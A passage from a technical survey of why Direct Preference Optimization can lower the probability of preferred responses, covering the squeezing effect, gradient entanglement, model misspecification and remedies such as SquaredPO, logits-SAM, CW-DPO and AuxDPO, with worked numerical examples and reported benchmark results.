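The other approach adds a supervised fine-tuning term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. Razin and colleagues show that this term always pushes that probability upward, with a strength equal to $\lambda$ times the squared length of the gradient of the response's log-probability. In the refusal experiment, the term also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

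The makeup of the pairs may explain this. If both responses comply with an unsafe request, the SFT term makes the preferred one more likely even though it complies too. Filtering tends to remove such pairs.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and others proposed in 2024, applies a similar correction only when it is needed. With $\rho(y)$ again standing for the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's, its loss is

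$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l) - \lambda\max\{0,\, -\log\rho(y_w)\}\big]\Big)$$

The extra term is zero while the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. If the response becomes less likely, the term increases the weight on its log-probability from 1 to $1 + \lambda$. Pal and others attributed displacement to pairs that differ by only a few edits, and showed in controlled settings that such pairs can cause it. The edit-distance results on UltraFeedback suggest that this explanation doesn't extend to ordinary preference data, but the correction in the loss doesn't depend on that explanation.

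### When displacement matters

Displacement is often harmless. DPO has improved many models' general ability to follow instructions, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that the lost probability usually goes to other good responses.

The risk is greater when few answers are acceptable. In mathematics, when a correct solution becomes less likely, almost all of the lost probability goes to incorrect ones, and several groups have found that DPO can reduce scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. In the refusal experiment, many different refusals would have been acceptable, but the model could also easily comply instead.

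The theory cannot yet predict which kind of displacement will occur for long responses. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how the probability of any other response changes, but the signs of its coefficients are hard to determine in general. The next section covers the squeezing effect, which is one account of where the probability goes.

The theory also simplifies how a network learns by treating each hidden embedding as a parameter that training can move independently. In a real network, all hidden embeddings come from the same weights, so changing one changes others. The formulas also describe only the direction of change at a given moment, not the result of a whole training run. The experiments with the CHES score suggest that the simplified theory captures an important part of the process, but they don't test each of its assumptions.

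### Gradient entanglement

A more general condition avoids treating the embeddings as free. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters. A small DPO step on a pair changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|s_w\|^2 - s_w \cdot s_l$$

The preferred response becomes less likely whenever the second term is larger than the first. Jian and colleagues derive this condition for a single gradient step. Researchers call this coupling of the two updates gradient entanglement. The CHES score approximates the same comparison with the sign reversed, and it takes much less compute because it needs no gradients.

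Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, extend the condition to other losses. They show that every loss in this family moves the parameters along the same two gradients and differs only in how strongly it weights them. If $d_w$ is the weight on raising the preferred response and $d_l$ the weight on lowering the rejected one, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

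$$d_w\|s_w\|^2 - d_l\, s_w \cdot s_l \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_w\, s_w \cdot s_l - d_l\|s_l\|^2$$

Suppose $s_w$ has length 10, $s_l$ has length 15, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so their dot product is 120. DPO always weights the two equally. If both weights are 1, the log-probability of the preferred response changes by 100 − 120 = −20 and that of the rejected response by 120 − 225 = −105. Both fall, but the margin grows by 85.

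In this example, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ must lie between 1.2 and 1.875 for the preferred response to become no less likely and the rejected one no more likely. Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. It narrows as the two gradients become more alike, and disappears if they point in exactly the same direction.

Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients during training so that the ratio stays near the middle of the band. In the example, the ratio becomes 1.5, so the preferred response rises by about 24 and the rejected one falls by about 37. Protecting the preferred response this way slows the margin's growth from 85 to 61.

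Calibration helped most in runs that went badly without it. On Mistral 7B, it raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But the uncalibrated DPO model scored 22.7 percent on ARC, a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score about 25 percent. SimPO averaged 36.4 with or without calibration. On Qwen2.5 7B, where the DPO run had not failed, calibration added only 0.5 points. These results suggest that calibration can prevent a collapse, but there is little evidence here that it improves a run that is already working.

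### Losses designed to resist displacement

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause in the KL penalty. They replace it with a general penalty, which adds up $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(\rho(y))$ over all responses. Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the KL divergence. If the slope of $f$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, the derivation of DPO still works, and the loss becomes

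$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(\rho(y_w)) - \beta f'(\rho(y_l))\big)$$

Pipano and colleagues prove that the loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. Each of those responses would then add a penalty proportional to $t \log t$, where $t$ is the policy's probability for the response divided by its reference value. This function is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, so the policy can reduce its penalty by cutting the probability of a response in the dataset to 37 percent of its reference value. The freed probability can go to responses that the penalty ignores. If one of those has at least as high a reward as both the preferred and the rejected response, every optimal policy cuts both to 37 percent of their reference values or less.

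Avoiding this requires $f$ to have its lowest point at $t = 1$ or above. Pipano and colleagues call such functions displacement-resistant. The condition is necessary, but they have not shown that it is sufficient. It also applies only to optimal policies, not to the path that training takes.

Pipano and colleagues' method, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. Its loss contains $\log\rho(y)/\rho(y)$ where DPO has $\log\rho(y)$. They describe this as a version of DPO in which $\beta$ grows when a response becomes less likely, which pulls the response's probability back towards the reference model's.

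The formula also makes the gradient shrink much sooner than in DPO. Suppose $\beta = 0.01$, the preferred response is as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one has become a hundred times less likely. The factor that scales the whole update starts at 0.5 and is now about 0.01 for SquaredPO and 0.49 for DPO. SquaredPO therefore pushes the rejected response down only weakly from this point, which probably limits the damage to the preferred one.

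Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and compared its summaries with those of the original model, using GPT-4 as the judge.

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Under DPO, 99.6 percent of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch continued to do so in each of the next three, compared with 4.2 percent under SquaredPO. However, SquaredPO barely improved on the original model at any point, so its main benefit here was avoiding the harm that DPO did in longer training.

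### Learning from comparisons between nearby models

Filtering discards pairs that may still contain useful information. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose ComPO, a method that keeps some of these pairs. It first trains with DPO on pairs that the reference model clearly separates, then uses the pairs whose two answers differ by at most 3 nats in log-probability under that model.

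For these pairs, ComPO tests 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the model's output layer instead of following the gradient of a preference loss. A change passes if it makes the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, on average. ComPO combines the results into a direction for the update, and takes a step only if more than 20 percent of the changes pass. A change that makes both responses less likely fails, even if it widens the margin between them.

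ComPO changes only the output layer, so the hidden embeddings stay fixed and displacement can't happen the way it does in the "No" and "Never" example. Longer responses can still affect each other through their shared unembeddings, but the test works against this too.

ComPO had a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than ordinary DPO for all four Mistral and Llama models. The gains ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct rising from 32.6 to 35.8 percent. DPO on only the clearly separated pairs did about as well as DPO on all the pairs, so the gains came mostly from the second stage. But on Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B-Instruct's score dropped from 14.4 to 10.5 percent.

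The evidence that ComPO prevents displacement is weaker. Chen, Chen and colleagues tracked one pair on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the log-probability of its preferred response rose by at most 0.033 nats, or about 3 percent in probability. Their criterion also selects different pairs than the CHES score does, because it compares how likely the two responses are under the reference model. Unrelated responses can be equally likely, and the log-probabilities of two similar refusals can differ by more than 3 nats because one is longer.

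## Where does the probability go when a rejected answer is pushed down?

Probabilities sum to 1, so when both responses in a pair become less likely, other text must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland (2025) argue in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that much of the lost probability goes to whichever output was already the most likely. They call this the squeezing effect and derive it from the softmax.

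### One update in three factors

A training step on one example also changes the model's predictions on others. Ren and Sutherland write this change as a product of three factors. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$ on a training example $x_u$ with target $y_u$, the log-probabilities on another example $x_o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u, y_u)$$

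The loss residual $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. In supervised fine-tuning, it equals the model's current probabilities with 1 subtracted from the target token's entry. If the target has probability 0.9, its entry is −0.1, so the step changes little.

The factor $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the network processes the two examples. It contains the dot products between their logit gradients and determines how far a step on $x_u$ moves the logits on $x_o$. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on images of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" on images of a 9, because the network processes the two digits similarly.

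The last factor, $A$, depends only on the current probabilities on $x_o$. It turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by those probabilities.

In a language model, an example is a prompt plus the response so far, and the contributions of all token positions are added together. DPO has one such sum for the preferred response and another, with the opposite sign, for the rejected one. Both are multiplied by the factor $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ from the DPO gradient. The term for the rejected response is often called the negative gradient, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such term.

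### Pushing down an unlikely token

Suppose four tokens could come next, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. The second is the preferred token and the last is the rejected one. Consider only the push against the rejected token, with a step size of 1 and logits that can move freely.

The step adds the vector of current probabilities to the logits and subtracts 1 from the rejected token's logit, so the four logits change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. Every logit except the rejected token's increases, and the most likely token's increases by far the most. The second row of the table shows the result.

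| Update | Token at 0.70 | Preferred token at 0.20 | Token at 0.09 | Token at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Push the 0.01 token down | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Push the 0.01 token down and the preferred token up | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| Push the 0.70 token down | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

The rejected token had almost no probability to lose, and it fell by only 0.008. The top token gained 0.10, mostly from the two tokens in between. The preferred token lost nearly a third of its probability.

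Ren and Sutherland prove that two parts of this pattern hold for any starting distribution: the rejected token becomes less likely, and the most likely of the other tokens becomes more likely. Whether each remaining token gains or loses probability depends on the distribution. For a small step, a token gains if its probability plus the rejected token's exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.54 here. The preferred token loses probability because its total is only 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21.

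If the rejected token is the one at 0.70, all three other tokens pass this test and gain probability, as the last row of the table shows. Squeezing is therefore worst when the model already gives one output most of the probability and the rejected output very little. This is common in off-policy training, where the responses come from people or other models. In on-policy training, the model generates the responses itself, so the rejected ones tend to be more likely already. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this partly explains why on-policy versions of DPO often perform better.

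### Why the preferred answer's push doesn't always cancel it

DPO also pushes the preferred token up. An equal step in its favour adds 1 to the preferred token's logit and subtracts the vector of current probabilities from the logits. This subtraction cancels the probabilities added by the step against the rejected token, so the net change is +1 to the preferred token's logit, −1 to the rejected token's and 0 to the others. In the third row of the table, the preferred token's probability doubles and the top token's falls.

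Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation, which occurs when both responses follow the same preceding text. Squeezing therefore can't explain the falls that Razin and colleagues observed with one-token responses to a single prompt. Those falls depend on overlap between the tokens' embeddings, and the example leaves out that overlap by letting the logits move freely.

In longer responses, the contexts soon differ. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), compares a response that begins "I think" with one that begins "I don't believe". Ren writes that only the first token's updates can fully cancel. The model still predicts the second token, where the responses first differ, from the same context in both. From the third token on, the contexts differ, so the model makes a separate prediction for each response.

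At those later positions, an opposing push offsets the push against the rejected response only to the extent that the contexts are similar. The kernel $K$ also carries the downward push to other prompts. Suppose all contexts have the four probabilities in the table, and a context from another prompt resembles a pair's rejected response more than its preferred one. In that context, the update on the pair pushes the 0.01 token down with strength 0.5 and the 0.09 token up with strength 0.2. The token at 0.20 falls to 0.18 and the top token rises to 0.72, although the update targeted neither.

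Ren argues that small losses of this kind accumulate over all the other pairs in the dataset and eventually outweigh a preferred response's own upward push. This requires the negative updates to have more influence overall than the positive ones, and the residuals suggest one reason they might. A preferred token's entry in the residual shrinks to 0.10 in size as its probability reaches 0.90, while a rejected token's entry grows to 0.99 as its probability drops to 0.01. DPO multiplies both by the same weight, so the weighting can't correct this imbalance.

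Ren's explanation is that positive updates "scatter", each raising a different token, while negative updates "unite" by sending probability to the same few likely tokens. Ren tested this in a model that has 16 tokens and predicts each one only from the one before it. Training on random positive sequences made the model's predictions flatter, and adding equally long negative sequences made them more concentrated.

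But that experiment doesn't isolate squeezing. The sequences were random, so by chance some tokens appeared more often in the positive ones and others in the negative ones. Those imbalances could concentrate the predictions even if the squeezing terms cancelled exactly.

Squeezing may help explain the hardest pair that Chen, Malladi and colleagues describe. The relative margin of the VPN advice over "You're welcome." became negative even though the pair's own gradient was strong. If updates from other pairs moved probability towards text that was already likely, they could have raised the probability of a short stock reply. This is only a guess, since the published losses don't show which updates were responsible.

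### Tracking the missing probability

To test the theory, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF and, separately, 5,000 from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of both answers, answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and scrambled words.

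During supervised fine-tuning, the preferred responses became steadily more likely, while the probability of similar responses rose at first and then fell. Under off-policy DPO, every tracked type of response ended up less likely, including the preferred ones, though their probability rose briefly in some runs.

The order of the declines fits the three-factor formula. Preferred responses lost probability more slowly than their paraphrases, and rejected responses lost it faster than theirs. Paraphrases of preferred responses also lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of rejected ones, although the model had trained on neither. But similarity to a rejected response can't easily explain why scrambled words lost probability so quickly too.

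Ren and Sutherland found the missing probability in the model's most likely tokens. At each position in a preferred response, they took the most likely token given the actual words so far, then summed these tokens' log-probabilities. On average, the sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, the log-probability of the preferred responses had risen from about −130 to −90 during supervised fine-tuning.

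Each token counted in this total continues the preferred response, not the tokens chosen before it, so the total doesn't belong to a response the model would write. Ren points out that the chosen tokens may not even form a grammatical sentence. The measurement shows that the model became much more confident at each position, but not which full responses became more likely.

The rise alone doesn't prove that squeezing caused it, since other changes can also concentrate the model's predictions. Runs with zero, one or ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning before DPO provide stronger evidence. Longer fine-tuning concentrates the predictions, which should make squeezing worse, and the tracked responses did lose probability faster.

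A later paper, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), reports the same pattern for Pythia-410M trained with DPO on HH-RLHF. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the most likely output rose by 5.85. The margin between preferred and rejected responses therefore grew by about 14 nats, which counts as success under DPO's objective.

Ren and Sutherland link this concentration to repetitive text. When a few tokens have very high probabilities, a model can more easily get caught in a loop. One response in Ren's thesis repeats "thank you for using me!" again and again.

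### Fine-tuning on both responses first

If squeezing is worst for unlikely rejected responses, making those responses more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland used supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected responses, then ran ordinary DPO. They compared this with the usual method, which fine-tunes only on the preferred responses before DPO.

They tested both versions on Qwen1.5-1.8B with HH-RLHF. After two epochs of supervised fine-tuning, each model went through up to six epochs of DPO. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku then compared the models' answers to about 1,000 test questions. The table shows how often the judges preferred the model that had trained on both responses.

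| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the extra fine-tuning made the answers slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected text. After DPO, the model with the extra fine-tuning gave better answers than the one without it. The size of the benefit varied by judge, and Claude's result after two epochs was within sampling error of an even split. Ren and Sutherland left degenerate answers out of the comparison, which may understate the benefit because the new method produced fewer of them.

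The log-probabilities changed as the theory predicts. Those of other responses declined more slowly during DPO. The total for the most likely tokens dropped when DPO began, because the rejected responses were now among the likely ones, and it was still well below the baseline's at the end of training.

Adding the rejected responses also doubled the data for supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the different starting distribution. The extra training didn't improve the model's answers before DPO, but it may have changed how the model responded to DPO.

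The remedy could also make some pairs harder to reverse. Fine-tuning on a rejected response raises its probability under the reference model, which can make a correctly ranked pair pessimistic or widen the gap in a pair that already was. Ren and Sutherland report win rates and average log-probabilities, but not how many pairs ended in the right order.

Ren considers the method generally safe when the rejected response is only slightly worse than the preferred one, but warns against fine-tuning on harmful text. Ren instead suggests fine-tuning on a varied set of acceptable answers, so that the rejected response no longer lies in a region of very low probability.

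### How well do the assumptions hold?

The theory assumes that similarities between examples stay fairly stable during training. The kernel may change, as long as an example that strongly influences another keeps doing so. Ren and Sutherland could check this directly for the digit classifier. The kernel's overall size changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits most influenced each other was fairly stable after the early epochs.

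Calculating the kernel for a language model would take too much computation, so the paper uses a lower bound, which is the observed change in log-probabilities divided by the sizes of the other two factors. This bound was fairly stable during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but that doesn't guarantee that the kernel was stable too.

On a separate measure, the average signed change in log-probability, fine-tuning on a paraphrase written by ChatGPT affected other ChatGPT text more than it affected the original response. This suggests that similarity in the model can differ from similarity in meaning, so a developer can't reliably predict which pairs will influence each other by comparing their content.

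The proof of the squeezing effect is narrower than the experiments. It covers one negative step on one token and assumes that only the output layer learns, while the hidden embeddings stay fixed. In a real run, the output layer and the embeddings both change over many steps.

The models were also small and were trained for eight epochs, while many of the DPO runs described earlier used only one. Squeezing has more time to build up in longer training, so a rise of 50 nats is probably not typical of ordinary runs.

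### Curvature in logit space

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) also assume fixed embeddings but track all the outputs at once. They split the loss residual into components along different directions in logit space. Each direction has a curvature $\lambda$, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the logits move in that direction.

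An ordinary supervised step of size $s$ shrinks the residual by multiplying each of its components by about $1 - s\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature for that component. A negative step multiplies each component by about $1 + s\lambda$ instead, so the residual grows. With $s = 1$, a component grows by about 30 percent where the curvature is 0.3 and by 1 percent where it is 0.01. Luo and colleagues attribute squeezing to this uneven growth.

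Their remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which first moves the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. For a negative step, this changes the growth factor to about $1 + s(\lambda - c\lambda^2)$, where $c$ depends on the size of the first move. The correction is largest where the curvature is high, which is where the residual would otherwise grow fastest.

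SAM normally almost doubles the computation, so Luo and colleagues apply its first step only to the output layer. This version, logits-SAM, added 2 to 3 percent to the training time. In GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, compared with ordinary training, SAM raised the log-probability of preferred responses, slowed the fall of rejected ones and stopped the most likely response from gaining probability.

The improvements in output quality were mostly modest. On HH-RLHF, logits-SAM raised the share of comparisons in which Pythia 2.8B's answers beat the human-preferred ones from 56.4 to 60.5 percent. Mistral 7B's score on Arena-Hard rose from 19.0 to 23.1 percent, but its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 13.1 to 13.9 percent.

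Logits-SAM can do worse than plain DPO if its first move is too large. On a summarization task, a move ten times the best size gave a win rate of 29.9 percent against human-preferred summaries, compared with 34.8 percent for plain DPO. Logits-SAM also had an extra setting to tune, which gives it some advantage in these comparisons.

Luo and colleagues repeated Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment on Gemma-2B-IT. The refusal rate on training prompts was 80.5 percent before DPO, 77.0 percent after DPO and 81.4 percent after DPO with logits-SAM. In the original experiment, DPO cut the rate to 54.8 percent. The new runs used a fifth of the original learning rate, which probably explains much of the difference.

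On held-out prompts, logits-SAM improved DPO's refusal rate from 70.8 to 75.4 percent. Both percentages fit a test set of 65 prompts, so this gain amounts to three more refusals. Combining logits-SAM with CHES filtering worked better than either alone and raised the refusal rate to 93.2 percent.

### Weakening the push on unlikely answers

Another approach is to reduce the negative gradient once a rejected response has become very unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* proposes this for text models. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, apply a similar idea to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Their method, cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO), multiplies the rejected response's part of the loss by a weight $c$:

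$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\log\rho(y_w) - c\,\log\rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad c = \sigma\Big(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l) - \ell_0}{\tau}\Big)$$

As before, $\rho$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The term $\bar\ell(y_l)$ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token. The parameter $\ell_0$ sets where the weight falls, and $\tau$ sets how sharply it falls. With $\ell_0 = -3$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the weight is 0.88 when $\bar\ell(y_l) = -2$ and 0.018 when $\bar\ell(y_l) = -5$.

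Besides weakening the push on the rejected response, the weight can keep the push on the preferred response strong. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred response is as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected response has lost 50 nats of log-probability and now averages −5 per token. Plain DPO scales both pushes by 0.007. CW-DPO scales the push on the rejected response by almost the same amount, 0.009, but scales the push on the preferred response by 0.48. In such cases, CW-DPO behaves much like DPO with an added supervised term for the preferred response.

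Zhang and colleagues tested CW-DPO on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is about 25 times the size of the largest model Ren and Sutherland used. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, CW-DPO scored 74.6 percent, DPO 71.1 and supervised fine-tuning 71.8. On MMBench, another test of image understanding, the scores were 89.6, 84.9 and 86.2 percent. Plain DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on both tests. That would fit harmful squeezing in a large model, but we can't tell from benchmark scores where the probability went.

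CW-DPO also changes the supervised stage, but the paper's description of that change conflicts with its formula. According to the text, the stage keeps rejected responses from becoming too unlikely, much like Ren and Sutherland's remedy. The formula instead penalizes the model when rejected responses become too likely, which would leave them in the low-probability region where squeezing is strongest.

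## Can a pair be too hard for the model to represent?

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the possible responses. A real model has a fixed number of parameters, and all its probabilities depend on them, so it may be unable to produce some combinations of probabilities. If no setting of the parameters reproduces the preferences in the data, statisticians call the model misspecified, and neither longer training nor a weaker pull towards the reference model would correct every pair.

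### What DPO does when no perfect fit exists

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out where DPO ends up in this case. The policy's implicit reward for a response is $\beta \log \rho(y)$, where $\rho$ is again the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. Each setting of the parameters produces one set of implicit rewards. If one of these sets matches the true rewards, up to a constant per prompt, DPO finds it given enough data. If none does, DPO picks the set that minimizes

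$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n(x,y,y')\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y') \,\|\, p_\theta(y \succ y')\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of times raters compared the two responses, $p^*$ is the true share who prefer $y$, and $p_\theta$ is the share that the implicit rewards predict. Geometrically, DPO projects the true rewards onto the surface of rewards the model can express.

When a perfect fit exists, every term in the sum is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts determine which pairs the policy fits well and which it fits poorly.

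### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and three responses, called A, B and C here, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, $t$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. The reference model has $t = 0$, so all three responses start equally likely.

With $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards are $t$, $-t$ and 0, up to a constant. The table compares them with the true rewards.

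| Pair, better response first | True reward difference | Difference the policy can express | Correct order requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | −2t | t below 0 |
| B over C | 2 | −t | t below 0 |
| A over C | 1 | t | t above 0 |

No value of $t$ ranks all three pairs correctly. A negative value gets two of them right and puts the best response first, while a positive value gets only one right.

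Suppose raters compare A with B 5 times, B with C 5 times, and A with C 50 times. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives

$$2 \cdot 5\,[\sigma(2t) - \sigma(-1)] + 5\,[\sigma(t) - \sigma(-2)] + 50\,[\sigma(t) - \sigma(1)] = 0$$

Each bracket is the policy's predicted share minus the true share. The 50 comparisons between A and C dominate, and the solution is $t = 0.40$. If each pair had ten comparisons, the solution would be $t = -0.43$.

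| Comparisons A–B, B–C, A–C | t | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

With the unequal counts, the best response ends up last and the average reward falls below its starting value. The labels contain no errors beyond the disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model describes, and the calculation finds the exact minimum of the loss, so the failure comes only from the policy's single parameter and the unequal counts.

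RLHF with an accurate reward model can't fail this way. The reference policy is one of its options and has no KL penalty, so the optimal policy's average reward must be at least as high as the reference policy's.

Even with equal counts, DPO can still lower the average reward. If the reference model has $t = 2$, it gives A a probability of 0.87, B 0.02 and C 0.12. DPO again lowers $t$ by 0.43, but most of the probability that A loses now goes to C, the worst response, so the average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87.

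The policy could rank any one of the example's three pairs correctly if that pair were the only one in the data, but it can't represent all three correct rankings at once.

### AuxDPO

The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, gives every response in the data an extra trainable number $\delta$, which can absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta + \delta_w - \delta_l\big) + \lambda\,\Big\|\,\text{average of } \delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big\|^2$$

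The average in the second term is over all responses in the data. Without this term, the offsets could account for every preference and the policy would learn nothing. The penalty restricts the offsets to combinations that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged if added to the rewards, at least for small moves away from the reference model.

In the example, the gradients of the three log-probabilities at $t = 0$ are 1, −1 and 0, so the offsets for A and B must be equal. The true rewards then split exactly:

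$$(1, 2, 0) = (-0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0) + (1.5,\; 1.5,\; 0)$$

The policy learns the first part, with $t = -0.5$, and the offsets account for the second. Every pair now fits perfectly, so the counts no longer matter. B gets a probability of 0.51, and the average reward rises to 1.20.

The theory is accurate only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, the exact RLHF optimum in this example is about $t = -1.0$, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only half as far.

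Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on language models. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They trained the model either on UltraFeedback or on pairs made from other MMLU-Pro questions, with the correct answer as the preferred response.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
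| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also improved the ranking of held-out pairs more than DPO did in all twelve combinations of model, test and training data. IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them.

These gains don't show that DPO lacked the capacity to fit the pairs. The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the data, and Gopalan and colleagues note that there are usually far fewer pairs than parameters. If the responses' gradients are also linearly independent, a small change in the parameters can adjust each implicit reward separately. Only zero offsets then satisfy the constraint exactly, so AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. In practice, the constraint is a soft penalty, so the offsets can be nonzero and may help for another reason, such as absorbing label noise.

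### The softmax bottleneck

The policy in the example works like the output layer of a very small language model. Its hidden embedding is the single number $t$, and the unembeddings of A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0. C can never be the most likely response because its unembedding lies between the other two. With a second dimension and unembeddings that don't lie on one line, the model could give the three responses any probabilities, and the conflict would disappear.

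Real models have the same kind of limit on a larger scale. Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens but computes all their logits from a hidden embedding with 4,096 numbers, so it can't produce every possible distribution over the next token. This restriction is known as the softmax bottleneck.

The restriction is weaker than it looks. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two hidden dimensions are enough to make any token the most likely one and give it the right probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. For example, if the unembeddings are spaced evenly around a circle, a hidden embedding that points towards one of them gives that token the highest logit, and lengthening the embedding brings the token's probability as close to 1 as desired.

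A single preference pair requires even less. The two responses share the same context up to the first token where they differ. The logit margin between the two tokens at that position is $(W_w - W_l) \cdot \mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden embedding of the shared context, and it can take any value as long as the tokens' unembeddings differ. If the network can move $\mathbf{h}$ without disturbing the other hidden embeddings, it can make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one by any factor.

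The bottleneck can still limit how well a model fits many contexts at once. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which the bottleneck partly restricted models in practice. In *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024), the researchers froze several models and trained new output layers of limited rank for them. Performance began to drop noticeably when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. Most models with a billion or more parameters have a hidden dimension larger than that.

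Godey and Artzi argue that training is the more serious problem. The loss produces a gradient with one entry per token in the vocabulary, and the output layer compresses it to the hidden dimension before it reaches the rest of the network. In five model families, 95 to 99 percent of the gradient's norm lay in directions that this compression removes.

To show the effect on learning, they invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A transformer can represent this language almost perfectly, but with a hidden dimension of 576, training became harder as the vocabulary grew. With 131,072 symbols, no learning rate they tried worked properly, even though each symbol occurred about 300 times on average in the training data.

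These were pretraining experiments, and the effect on a preference pair is probably milder. The lost part of the gradient has 95 to 99 percent of the original norm, but the surviving part is at right angles to it and so still has 14 to 31 percent. At the token where the two responses first differ, this surviving part moves the hidden embedding along $W_w - W_l$, which always raises the margin. The compression mainly affects other tokens, as in the earlier example where pushing down "Never" raised "Yes".

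### Low-rank adapters

Many preference-tuning runs add a further limit by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but a correction of rank 16 has only about 131,000 trainable numbers.

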